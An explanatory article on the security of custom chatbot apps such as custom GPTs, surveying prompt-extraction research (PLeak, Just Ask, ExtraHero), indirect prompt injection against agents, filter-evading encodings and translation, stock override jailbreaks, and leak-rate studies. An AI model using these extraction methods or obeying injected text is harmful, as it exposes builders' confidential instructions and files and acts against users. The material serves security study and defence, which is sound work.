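# Security of customisable chatbot apps: prompt extraction, tool abuse and permission escape

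## What a customisable chatbot app is made of, and who trusts whom

A customisable chatbot app is an assistant built by configuring a general language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, instead of training a new one. The builder, a person or firm, writes instructions in ordinary language, uploads reference files and sometimes connects the app to an outside service. Most of this takes no code. A platform hosts the app, runs the model and sets the technical permissions. The best-known examples are OpenAI's custom GPTs, which run inside ChatGPT. ByteDance's Coze and Quora's Poe host similar bots.

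Builders often put material they would rather keep private into apps that strangers can use. This leads to two kinds of problems. In prompt extraction, someone gets an app to reveal its hidden instructions, word for word or in substance. In permission escape, an app does something that its builder, its user or the platform did not allow, such as misusing a service it can reach. Both problems depend largely on how the app works internally.

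### The parts of an app

In this invented example, a small travel agency builds an app to help its customers find and book hotels. The app has the same parts as a real custom GPT.

The system prompt is the builder's written instructions, which the platform places before the user's messages and normally hides from the user. OpenAI's help page for builders, *Creating and editing GPTs*, says these instructions apply to every conversation and guide the app's tone, structure and decisions. The travel agency's instructions tell the model to keep answers short, discuss only travel, prefer partner hotels, never offer a price that leaves less than a certain margin, and keep these instructions confidential.

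Knowledge files are documents that the builder uploads for the app to consult. A custom GPT can hold up to 20, each as large as 512 MB. The agency uploads one spreadsheet of the room rates it has negotiated with hotels, which would be useful to its competitors. OpenAI advises builders to put reference material in files and rules in the instructions. This advice is about getting good answers and doesn't mean that secrets are safer in files.

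The builder can also switch on built-in tools, including web search, image generation and a tool that runs code to analyse data. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it away from everything else on the platform's machines.

The builder can also define actions, which are connections that let the app call outside services over the internet. The agency's app has one that makes bookings. OpenAI also offers ready-made connections to services such as Slack and Google Drive. It calls these "apps", but "connected services" is a clearer name. A custom GPT can use actions or connected services, but not both at once.

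The last component is the conversation itself. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, custom GPTs don't use saved memory or earlier conversations, so each chat starts fresh. On the web, however, a user can type @ in an ordinary chat to bring in a GPT, and the conversation keeps its existing context. If a customer brings in the travel app halfway through a chat about her divorce, the app can therefore see what she has already written about the divorce.

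The builder does not fully control which model the app uses. The agency can recommend a model, but users can switch to another, and OpenAI moves GPTs to a similar current model when it retires an old one. So the agency may test its instructions on one model while its customers use another, which might follow them less closely.

### One stream of text

These parts look separate on the builder's screen. They do not stay separate. A language model takes in one sequence of text and continues it, so the platform's software has to combine everything into that sequence. Suppose a customer asks the travel app for two nights in Lisbon in May. Details differ between platforms, but the process goes roughly like this:

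1. The software starts with the platform's own rules, then adds the agency's system prompt.
2. It adds a description of each tool the model may use. For the booking action, this covers what the action does and what details it needs, such as a hotel, dates and a guest's name.
3. It adds the conversation so far, ending with the customer's request.
4. It searches the rates file and pastes in the passages that seem relevant to Lisbon.
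5. The model writes a continuation. This may be an answer to the customer, or it may be a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format.
6. If it is a tool request, the software carries it out, pastes the result in as more text, and runs the model again.

Two things about this process matter for nearly every attack. First, the model can repeat anything it can read. Once the margin rule and the Lisbon rates are in the sequence, only the model's own behaviour or a later filter keeps them out of the reply. Second, the model never operates the booking system directly. It writes text, and ordinary software acts on that text, so software can refuse before acting.

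A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can't reliably keep them apart. Platforms put markers around each stretch of text to show where it came from, and developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a user's message, and a user's message more weight than a web page. This learned behaviour sometimes fails. A well-written database program can send a command and a customer's name to the database through separate channels, so the database engine treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command.

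A deeper difficulty is that instructions and data overlap. A customer might paste in an email from her husband that reads "get the one with the pool", and a good assistant should act on it. A hotel's web page might tell guests to mention a code when booking to get late checkout, and it would be useful for the app to do so. A filter that removed every command from pasted or retrieved text would make the app safer but much less useful. The model therefore has to decide case by case, from the text alone, whose instructions to follow.

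Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text, usually to work against the builder or the platform, perhaps to get at the agency's rates. In indirect prompt injection, the model reads the text in a web page, a file or a tool result while doing its job. Someone who plants such text on a hotel's web page is usually working against the user, who asked an innocent question and may see nothing odd in the answer.

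### Four parties with different secrets

An app brings together a builder, a user, a platform and often an outside service. Each has to trust the others with something.

The builder wants to hide the instructions and files from users, especially competitors who pose as users. It also wants the app to stick to its purpose, since the agency's name is on whatever the app writes. But the builder has trouble noticing an attack, because OpenAI does not let builders view individual conversations with their GPTs. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the agency can't check the chat logs for signs that someone extracted its hotel rates.

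The user wants the conversation to stay private and the app to do only what she asked. Builders can't view conversations, but they can still receive parts of her input. When an app uses an outside service, relevant parts of her input may go to that service, which the builder may run, and OpenAI neither audits nor controls what the service does with them. The travel agency, for example, can't open the chat, but its booking server receives whatever the action sends. If she uses the app through her employer's Enterprise account or a university's Edu account, someone else may also be able to read her conversations, because GPT conversations there are available through a compliance system, as OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains.

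The platform must protect its own instructions and machines and keep each customer's data separate. It is also the only party that can enforce much, because its software sits between the model and everything else.

The outside service is meant to serve only people with a right to its data and functions, but it receives requests without the reasons for them. When the travel app sends a properly formatted booking, the booking server can check the dates and the account, but it can't check whether the customer wanted the room or whether a sentence on a hotel's web page caused the request.

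### Stated and enforced limits

Builders and platforms restrict apps in two ways. A stated limit is only an instruction in the system prompt, and the model may not follow it. An enforced limit comes from software outside the model, such as an access check or a blocked network route. It holds whatever the model writes, unless the software has bugs, which it sometimes does.

For example, the agency's rule about margins is a stated limit if it appears only in the instructions, and a persuasive customer might get around it. The agency could instead program its booking server to reject any price below the minimum. The app might still promise too large a discount, but no booking at that price would go through.

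OpenAI gives organisations an enforced limit of this kind for actions. The owner of a workspace, which is an organisation's shared ChatGPT account, can restrict the actions of GPTs made there to a list of approved internet domains. An empty list blocks all actions, and approving a domain also approves its subdomains. The list strongly limits where requests can go, but it doesn't restrict what permitted requests contain. If the agency's booking server is on the list, a GPT can still send it a booking in the wrong name.

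Approval prompts fall somewhere in between. Depending on the action and the GPT's setup, ChatGPT may ask the user for approval before it sends information or runs the action. The software does wait for an answer, but the protection then depends on whether the user reads the request.

Some secrets are hard to protect with an enforced limit because the app needs to use them. The travel app, for example, has to read the negotiated rates to quote prices. The agency could keep the file on its own server and release one price at a time, which would at least prevent the model from accessing the full list. If the agency uploads the file as knowledge instead, keeping the rates secret depends on the platform's controls and on the model not revealing them.

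With these parts in place, quite a lot could go wrong with the travel app:

- A customer could get the app to recite its instructions, including the margin rule.
- A competitor could copy the rates file, all at once or one hotel at a time.
- A student could use the app as a free general chatbot and have it write essays at the agency's expense or under its name.
- Planted text on a hotel's web page could make the app book the wrong room.
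- A fault in the platform's permission checks could show one customer another customer's files.
- The booking action could collect far more of a conversation than a booking needs.
- A rival could publish a near-identical app and call it its own.

### From custom GPTs to plugins

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023 and opened the GPT Store, a public directory of them, in January 2024. By then users had made about three million GPTs. That figure includes every GPT created, so it is a poor guide to how many were open to strangers or how many were used.

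ChatGPT plugins, an older product that OpenAI withdrew in April 2024, connected ChatGPT to outside services. Coursera notes that making a plugin, unlike making a GPT, took coding knowledge. OpenAI has since reused the name for something else, so older articles about "ChatGPT plugins" are easy to misread.

Microsoft followed with a GPT builder for consumers in March 2024 but dropped it about three months later. In July it deleted every GPT made with the tool. According to ZDNET's *Microsoft scraps Copilot Pro GPT Builder after just 3 months*, the company advised builders to copy their instructions and paste them somewhere else. Google released Gems, its equivalent of custom GPTs, in August 2024, according to Digital Trends' *Google is replacing Gems with Skills* (2026). OpenAI added a directory of connected services to ChatGPT in December 2025.

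In 2026 OpenAI decided to retire custom GPTs in favour of the new plugins. By September, personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs, and most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create them on October 26. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement for December 11, 2026. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* found that date unchanged on OpenAI's pages on December 4. Existing GPTs still ran as of December 5.

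The deadline is later for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and for Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral. In late October OpenAI gave this later deadline as February 11, 2027, but both Comms With AI and Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, give February 28, so OpenAI seems to have moved it. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the timetable for a public GPT from an Enterprise workspace depends on where the builder made it, not on the user's plan.

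Google is making much the same change. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* that Gems on personal accounts became read-only on November 17, 2026, and that Google will remove them on December 17. Business customers keep theirs until at least March 2027, and education customers until at least June 2027.

A plugin, in the new sense, is an installable package of skills, connected services or both. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes a skill as a folder with a main instruction file and, where needed, scripts, templates and reference documents. A plugin connects to an outside service through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to a model. The server defines which tools the model can call and what sign-in they require.

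Builders with access to OpenAI's migration tool don't have to start again, but it doesn't move everything. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) set out the main gaps in September. Two Peruvian articles, enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) and Gestión's *OpenAI eliminará los ChatGPT personalizados desde el 11 de diciembre*, covered OpenAI's later notice to users.

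| Part of a custom GPT | What happens on migration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Become a skill | Info Data |
| Knowledge files | Can move to the plugin as reference files | Gestión |
| Unpublished drafts and changes | Do not move | Blanco |
| Custom actions | Often need rebuilding, as supported connections or MCP servers | Info Data |
| Conversation starters | May not move | Info Data |
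| Past conversations | May not move to the plugin, but users can still open them in ChatGPT | Info Data, enlinea.pe |
| Other people's access | Does not move; the builder must share the plugin again | enlinea.pe |

The travel agency would keep its instructions and its rates file but would probably have to rebuild its booking action. It would also have to find its customers again. It could submit the plugin to OpenAI's public directory, which doesn't accept every submission, or send people a ZIP file, which would put the agency's instructions on their computers.

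The bigger change is in who has to trust whom. A customer used to go to the travel app, a separate assistant that started each chat with no memory of her. A plugin works inside her ordinary chats instead. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant, so the agency's instructions can be in the same chat as her other plugins and her connected email, though each connection keeps its own permissions. Skills can contain code as well as text. ChatGPT scans uploaded skills and blocks some of them, but OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* tells users to review a skill themselves before uploading it and to make sure they trust its source.

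## How hidden instructions are extracted

A customer can get the travel agency's margin rule without breaking into anything. The model can repeat whatever it reads, so she only needs a request that it answers instead of refusing.

### Why a secrecy instruction can fail

Chatbots often repeat, summarise and translate earlier text. The travel app might repeat a hotel's address or translate its last answer into Portuguese, and it can do the same with its system prompt. The agency's line about keeping the prompt confidential is only a written instruction, and it competes with the user's request.

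Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked at this competition inside three open models, all small by current standards. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each new token, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight, which sets how much it influences the result. The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy instructions and 200 extraction requests, which made 200,000 tests per model, and calculated this ratio:

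secrecy share = A(secrecy) ÷ (A(secrecy) + A(request))

Here A(secrecy) is the average attention on the tokens of the secrecy instruction, and A(request) is the average attention on the tokens of the attacker's request. The share tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, and the difference appeared as early as the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this "attention drift".

Extraction seems to start with a small difference in scores. The model scores how well each earlier token fits what it is about to write, and the user's request tends to score slightly higher than the secrecy instruction because the reply is a response to the request. In successful attacks on Mistral-7B, about 8.7% of the request's tokens scored zero or higher, compared with 5.8% of the secrecy instruction's. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising the number e to the power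 of each score and dividing by the total, which turns a modest lead in score into a much larger lead in weight.

Attention drift may be partly a symptom of compliance, because a model that is about to comply with a request would probably attend to it whatever made it comply. Still, secrecy instructions clearly fail in practice, since about 52% of the leaking apps in the same study had one.

### Ways of asking

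The simplest attack is to ask the chatbot for its instructions. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, wrote five such requests and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They tested these on 11 models, using known prompts so they could check the results. On every model, the attack recovered at least 90% of the text of more than half the prompts. On GPT-4 it did so for 86% of them, for less than a dollar each. GPT-4 and some other models had markers around the system prompt, but these didn't stop the leaks.

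Developers have since trained models to refuse many direct requests, so attackers disguise what they are asking for. They might give a false purpose, posing as a developer fixing a fault or an auditor with a deadline, or claim that other chatbots share their instructions freely. This sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to keep secrets, but it doesn't always work. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented a request to Claude Opus 4.5 as a matter of regulatory compliance. The model identified the tactic in its reply and gave only a partial answer, though a series of five questions then got more out of it.

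Attackers can also disguise the request as a conversion job by asking for the instructions in an unusual format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested this on seven models with 46 system prompts that direct questions had failed to extract. On GPT-4.1-mini, one format used for configuration files produced leaks from 44 of the 46 prompts, while Morse code produced leaks from only 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked from 28 prompts in the same configuration format. That format probably works well because system prompts already resemble configuration settings, so writing them out that way seems like routine work. The counts include leaks of any size, even paraphrases and fragments, as judged by another model, so they don't mean that the attacker got 44 complete prompts.

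Translation works similarly and can also get past filters. If a platform's filter checks replies for the English wording of the system prompt, a Finnish version will pass, and the attacker can then translate it back.

An attacker can also fill the conversation with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers every question, including questions about its instructions. Language models are very good at continuing patterns, and enough examples can outweigh a rule stated once. This method is better known as a way to get a model to write forbidden content.

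Finally, the attacker can spread the request over several turns. She might start with a harmless question about what the app does, then ask how it handles difficult cases, and work towards the exact wording. Or she might misstate the instructions and wait for the model to correct her. No single question reveals much, and each answer makes the next question seem natural. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which several rounds of questioning raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. The survey attributes the increase partly to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user.

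### Telling a real prompt from an invention

A success rate means little without knowing what counts as success. Models can easily write a convincing system prompt that has nothing to do with the real one, and researchers measure the difference in several ways. Suppose the travel agency's prompt were these 20 words:

"You help customers book hotels. Discuss only travel. Recommend partner hotels first. Never accept a profit margin below 12 percent."

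The table scores four possible results. The entries for similarity of meaning are rough estimates, because the actual score depends on the software used.

| What the attacker gets | Identical text | Every sentence present | Words recovered in order | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full prompt after a short introduction | No | Yes | 20 of 20 | Very high |
| The full prompt, but with "Always" in place of "Never" | No | No | 19 of 20 | High |
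| "I assist people with hotel reservations, stick to travel topics, suggest our partners before others and keep at least a 12 percent margin." | No | No | 4 of 20 | High |
| "You are a friendly travel assistant. Be helpful and accurate. Respect privacy. Decline harmful requests." | No | No | 2 of 20 | Moderate |

"Exact match" can mean either of the first two measures. Zhang and colleagues count a match if every sentence of the prompt appears somewhere in the guess. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) requires the guess to be identical to the prompt apart from punctuation, and uses a separate measure, substring match, to allow extra text around the prompt. The first result in the table would be an exact match under Zhang and colleagues' definition but not under *PLeak*'s.

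Overlap is the share of the true prompt's words that appear in the guess in the right order. Zhang and colleagues accept guesses with an overlap of 90% or more, so they would accept the version with "Always", even though it reverses the agency's most valuable rule, and would reject the faithful paraphrase, which scores 20%. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about an agent that reads a calendar. A version that told the agent to refuse the task scored 84 out of 100 on an overlap measure, while a faithful rewrite scored 27.

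Semantic similarity is meant to fix this. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. This method gives credit for paraphrases, but it can also raise the score of a guess that only gets the subject right, such as a vague description of a travel assistant when the hidden prompt is for one.

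All of these measures need the true prompt, which a real attacker doesn't have. The usual substitute is to ask several times, in different ways, and check whether the answers match. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate from this agreement how much of the real prompt each one contained. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time on most of the models they examined. For real apps, Yang and colleagues asked the developers to confirm a leak where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same request gave a consistent answer in at least 7 of 10 tries and two researchers agreed that it was a leak.

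Agreement goes wrong when the model keeps inventing the same thing. Suppose the travel app gives the last answer in the table, and a second request produces this:

"You are a helpful travel assistant. Be accurate and friendly. Respect privacy. Refuse harmful requests."

The two answers share 11 of their 15 words in order, and an embedding comparison would probably score them as nearly the same. Yet each contains only 2 of the true prompt's 20 words. The answers agree because the same model wrote both, and its guesses at a travel assistant's instructions are fairly similar each time, so asking ten more times would add very little evidence.

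Agreement on an arbitrary detail is much stronger evidence that the extracted text is real. If the answers to several unrelated questions all mention a 12 percent margin, the number probably came from the prompt, because a model is unlikely to invent the same figure each time. An attacker can also give the extracted text to a model and compare its behaviour with the real app's, as Hui and colleagues suggest. This works best with unusual requests, since almost any travel prompt will produce similar answers to "find me a hotel in Lisbon".

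### PLeak: searching for the question

The plain requests of 2023 came from people guessing what might work. PLeak, from 2024, made this a search problem. Its queries can look like nonsense, because the only goal is to make a model repeat the text that came before them. The search runs on the attacker's own computer, using an open model and a small set of practice prompts:

1. Start with a short query, usually about 12 random tokens, and place it after each practice prompt.
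2. Calculate how likely the model is to reply with the first few tokens of that prompt.
3. For each position in the query, estimate which replacement tokens would make this reply more likely. Test the most promising ones and keep the best.
4. Repeat until no replacement helps, then aim for a longer stretch of the prompts, until the query works for their full length.
5. Send several finished queries to the real app and keep the longest text that two of the replies share.

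The number that the search tries to reduce, called the loss, is:

loss(q, t) = − Σₚ (1/t) × Σᵢ log P(pᵢ | p, q, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the query, p is a practice prompt, and t is the number of prompt tokens the search is currently targeting, so i runs from 1 to t. P is the probability that the model writes the next correct token, given the prompt, the query and the tokens it has already repeated. The loss falls as correct repetition becomes more likely. Trying every possible replacement would take far too long, so the search chooses candidates using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes.

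Extraction is much easier if the attack starts with the first few tokens of the hidden prompt, because a model that has started to quote a text tends to continue. Comparing several replies also helps, because a stray remark in one is unlikely to appear in another. PLeak can also make the app alter its reply in a way the attacker can reverse, which gets past filters that look for the exact prompt.

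Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on 50 Poe apps whose builders had made their prompts public, so the researchers could check every result. PLeak recovered 68% of the prompts exactly with four queries, and 42% with one. The best set of handwritten requests recovered 20%. The queries came from a search on Llama 2, although the apps ran on various other models, so an attacker didn't need to know which model an app used.

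The prompts were short, though, averaging about 97 tokens, and the models are now old. Developers can also easily train a model to resist a fixed query once it becomes public. Zheng and colleagues later tested PLeak on GPT-4o, where its best attempt had a semantic similarity of only 0.45 to the real prompt.

### Just Ask: an agent that chooses its questions

*Just Ask* replaces the fixed query with an AI agent that reads each reply and decides what to try next. The idea came from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code revealed its system prompt when the researchers asked for it. Its subagents, the helper agents it assigns tasks to, refused at first. The researchers then told Claude Code to use extraction tactics on the subagents, and it got their prompts too.

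The agent has 14 tactics that take a single question and 14 patterns for longer conversations. The researchers wrote this list, and it doesn't change. What the agent does for itself is write the questions and learn which tactics suit each target. It picks the tactic with the highest score on this formula:

score = success rate + √2 × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the total number of attempts so far, and n is the number that used this tactic. The second part is a bonus for tactics the agent has rarely used. After ten attempts, for instance, a tactic that worked in three of six attempts scores about 1.4. One that failed in its only attempt scores about 2.1, so the agent would try it again.

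In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran the agent against 41 models, including GPT-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported success on all of them. A single request asking the model to reflect on itself was enough for 33 models, while the other 8 needed longer conversations.

That 100% overstates how much was extracted. Success meant an average agreement of at least 0.7 between repeated answers, and the rate drops to 46% with a threshold of 0.85. The researchers graded about 2% of what they recovered as the actual text of a prompt and 29% as a detailed description of specific rules. The remaining 68% or so was basic identity and generic guidelines, much like the travel app's invented answers.

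Some of the targets may not have had a hidden prompt at all. The researchers reached the models through a programming interface, where the developer normally supplies the system prompt. A model with no instructions can still describe how it was trained to behave, and it may do so consistently. The hardest case, GPT-5.2-codex, took 11 turns and ended with the model writing a "fictional" template, which could reflect real instructions but would look the same if the model had invented it.

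The models' claims about who made them show that this is a real problem. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer at least some of the time, and six never named the right one. StepFun's Step3 called itself a DeepSeek model under three tactics and an OpenAI model under another, yet it passed the agreement test with a score of 0.77. Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt, but they could only measure this where the true prompt was known. They acknowledge that in other cases the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

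Their tests with a known prompt are more convincing. They gave four models the same 1,168-token system prompt and allowed each attack three attempts. The table shows the best semantic similarity each attack reached. Raccoon is a collection of handwritten requests, and the inversion method trains a model to guess the prompt from an app's replies.

| Attack | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
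|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Ask | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Inversion | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |

Just Ask came first only on GPT-4o. Its advantage is that it does fairly well on every model, while the handwritten requests do extremely well on some and worse on others. It also needs time to learn. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that made a plain request scored 0.801 in three attempts, beating Just Ask. With five attempts, Just Ask reached 0.867, while the plain request scored 0.800.

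The agent has also closely reproduced the prompts of some real products. Its version of the prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. For Google's Gemini CLI, a programming tool whose prompt is visible in its source code, the agent scored 0.872, lower than the 0.919 for Raccoon's requests.

### ExtraHero: when the app shows little text

Some apps reveal much less output to an attacker. An agent that operates a phone or web browser may only click and type, with its reasoning hidden. Its system prompt is also likely to be long, with descriptions of tools and rules for using them. Li and colleagues found that an existing attack became less effective as prompts grew longer, and even less effective when the system showed only its final answer.

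The ExtraHero method first extracts a rough version of the whole system prompt, using a template of what such prompts usually contain, such as a role, tools and safety rules. It then refines this version one part at a time. One model generates a question for the chatbot, and another uses the reply to improve the current guess and describe what still seems to be missing. The first model uses that description to write its next question.

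A separate check detects wasted effort. If new words stop appearing and the description of what is missing has settled, the search moves on. If the guess keeps gaining new words but that description hardly changes, the method starts again with a different approach, on the assumption that the target is making things up.

Li and colleagues compared ExtraHero with five earlier attacks. One was a direct request for the prompt, one had the model continue from the presumed opening of its prompt, and three reconstructed the prompt from the model's answers to ordinary questions. The first target was a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 different system prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The prompts ExtraHero extracted averaged 75 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 63 for the best earlier attack. ExtraHero also recovered 31% of the prompts' key terms, such as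 tool names and specific rules, while the best earlier attack recovered 20%.

They then tested six agents that operate screens. The request appeared as text on a web page the agent was reading, which made this indirect prompt injection. The agent typed its answer.

| Agent | Runs on | ExtraHero: similarity of meaning (out of 100) | ExtraHero: key terms recovered | Best earlier attack: key terms recovered |
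|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82.5 | 76.9% | 0% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 82.5 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Browser Use | Web | 86.2 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| SeeAct | Web | 78.0 | 4.0% | 0% |
| Agent-S | PC | 86.8 | 34.6% | 8.7% |
| UFO | PC | 79.3 | 17.1% | 3.3% |

The similarity scores are all high, but the share of key terms recovered ranges from 4% to 77%. With SeeAct, ExtraHero recovered the general idea of the prompt but almost none of the details. One earlier attack on MobileAgent scored 74 for similarity but recovered no key terms. A competitor who wants to copy an agent needs those details, so the share of key terms is probably the better measure of how much the builder has lost.

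An extracted prompt may also help with other attacks. Li and colleagues used prompt injection to try to make the GPT-4o chatbot print a particular sentence. This worked 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with the one ExtraHero extracted. But the attacks that included an extracted prompt also worded the injected command differently. Adding text from the weakest extraction method, which recovered less than 1% of the key terms, still raised the success rate to 41%, so much of the improvement may have come from the new wording.

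## How many published apps reveal their instructions

Most published apps reveal their instructions to anyone who asks in the right way. In six studies from 2023 to 2025, between 80% and 99% of the OpenAI custom GPTs tested did so. The range doesn't show whether the apps became more or less safe over time, because the researchers chose different apps, tried harder in some studies than in others, and counted leaks differently.

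Custom GPTs are unusually easy to test in bulk. OpenAI places the same sentence before every builder's instructions, so an attacker knows how the hidden text begins and can ask for everything from that point on. A script can send the same request to thousands of apps.

### The first counts

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 216 apps soon after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs. Sixteen were OpenAI's own and 200 came from an online list. With up to three attempts per app, the researchers extracted 210 of the 216 prompts, or 97.2%. The six apps whose prompts they failed to extract all lacked the tool for running code. The researchers also obtained uploaded files from all 24 apps on which they tried this, a much smaller sample.

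*A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) started with the 10,000 GPTs with the most conversations in February 2024, of which 7,706 were still open to the public. One request got 87.4% of them to reveal their instructions. Repeating it to the apps that had refused raised the total to 89.3%, and asking in three languages how to build an identical app raised it to 89.8%.

The researchers then tested the 500 most used apps every week from March to August. The success rate was more than 10% lower for this group. Of the 196 apps that stayed in the top 500 throughout, 110 leaked their instructions every time, 12 never did, and 36 leaked them at first and later stopped. They suggest that builders were adding protection, though changes by OpenAI could have had the same effect.

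Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 1,000 apps for *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*. They favoured apps that could analyse data, run code or handle files, because the team linked these features to security risks. They extracted prompts from 92% of the apps and files from 41.2%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues got file contents from 12.7% of the apps that had files, so the 100% figure from 2023 was far from typical. Custom GPTs ran on GPT-4 at this time.

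### Larger samples and more persistent attacks

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tested 10,000 GPTs between July and October 2024, including many that few people used. Their attack had three phases, and an app moved to the next phase only if it resisted the one before:

1. Simple requests, with up to 10 attempts per app, extracted 9,515 prompts, or 95.1%.
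2. Requests disguised as other jobs, such as checking spelling, extracted 161 more. The researchers then rewrote the requests by hand for the apps that still refused, and this extracted another 217.
3. For the last 107 apps, the researchers asked about the app's purpose over several turns and had it help write a prompt for a similar chatbot. They judged 54 of the results close enough to count as reconstructions.

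The headline figure of 98.8% comes from the first two phases, although the counts come to 98.9%. It excludes the third phase, which produced only imitations of the hidden prompts.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, used a single request and marked each app as leaking or not. The leak rate ranged from 88.54% for image-generation apps to 95.31% for programming apps. Their summary and the peer-reviewed version, *Unsafe by design?* (2025), both give an overall rate of 92.20% for 14,904 apps. Later work such as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) repeats these numbers.

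The leak rate seems to be based on far fewer apps than the 14,904 accessible ones the researchers sampled at random. The counts for the nine categories add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 apps, or 92.9%. Most of the 14,904 apps were in two catch-all categories, and the results cover only 200 apps from each. A sample of 4,648 is still large, so the difference affects the precision of the result more than its meaning.

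Ogundoyin and colleagues also sent the request to eight of OpenAI's ordinary models, and none leaked. They take this as evidence that customising a model makes it less secure. The comparison is weak for prompt leakage, because the request asked for text starting with the stock opening of a custom GPT's instructions, and ordinary ChatGPT doesn't have that opening.

### The most popular apps in 2025

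*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested the top-ranked apps in each category of the store. By then, custom GPTs ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking. A basic request for an app's instructions worked on 80.2% of the apps (77 of 96). It worked on all of OpenAI's own GPTs and all the research apps, but on only two-thirds of the writing apps.

The researchers then tried 12 other methods on the apps that had resisted. Filling the conversation with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies worked best, succeeding on 84.2% of them. Writing the request in hexadecimal, a number code that computers use, worked on 63.2%. Three well-known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, didn't work on any: telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, to play a character without restrictions, or to simulate another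 AI. Wu and colleagues think OpenAI has probably trained its models to recognise them.

The 84.2% is based on only the 19 apps that had resisted the basic request. The best method worked on 16 of them, and one more or one fewer success would have changed the rate by about five percentage points. Adding those 16 to the first 77 gives at least 93 leaks among 96 apps, or 96.9%. A determined attacker in 2025 therefore did about as well as Yu and colleagues had in 2023.

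Every request for details of tools and files succeeded. The requests covered three built-in tools, 40 tools that builders had added and 24 knowledge files, though the files belonged to only five apps.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Apps behind the figure | Effort | Prompts leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216, mostly from an online list | Up to three attempts | 97.2% |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 7,706 of the most used | One request | 87.4% |
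| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | The same 7,706 | A repeat, then a different request | 89.8% |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000, favouring code and file tools | Scripted test | 92.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | 10,000, from little used to popular | Up to 10 attempts with simple requests | 95.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | The same 10,000 | Disguised and handwritten requests added | 98.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,648, from a random sample | One request | 92.9% |
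| Wu and colleagues | 96 top-ranked | Basic request | 80.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | The same 96 | Best other method added | At least 96.9% |

The difference is partly due to which apps were tested. The most popular apps seem better protected against simple requests, perhaps because their builders have more to lose. The leak rate was lower for the weekly top 500 in 2024 and for the top-ranked apps in 2025 than for broader samples. The travel agency's app has a modest number of users, so it is probably more like the apps in the broader samples.

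Two studies could rate the same app's safety very differently if one makes more attempts than the other. If an app has a 40% chance of leaking on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 78% chance of leaking at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.6³) and a more than 99% chance in 10.

A 40% leak rate can mean that 40 apps in 100 always leak and the other 60 never do, so retrying the same request gains nothing. Real apps in 2024 were closer to this than to all having the same chance of leaking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' first request failed on 973 apps, and repeating it worked on 148 of them, or about 15%. If every app had had the same 87.4% chance of leaking each time, the repeat would have worked on about 850.

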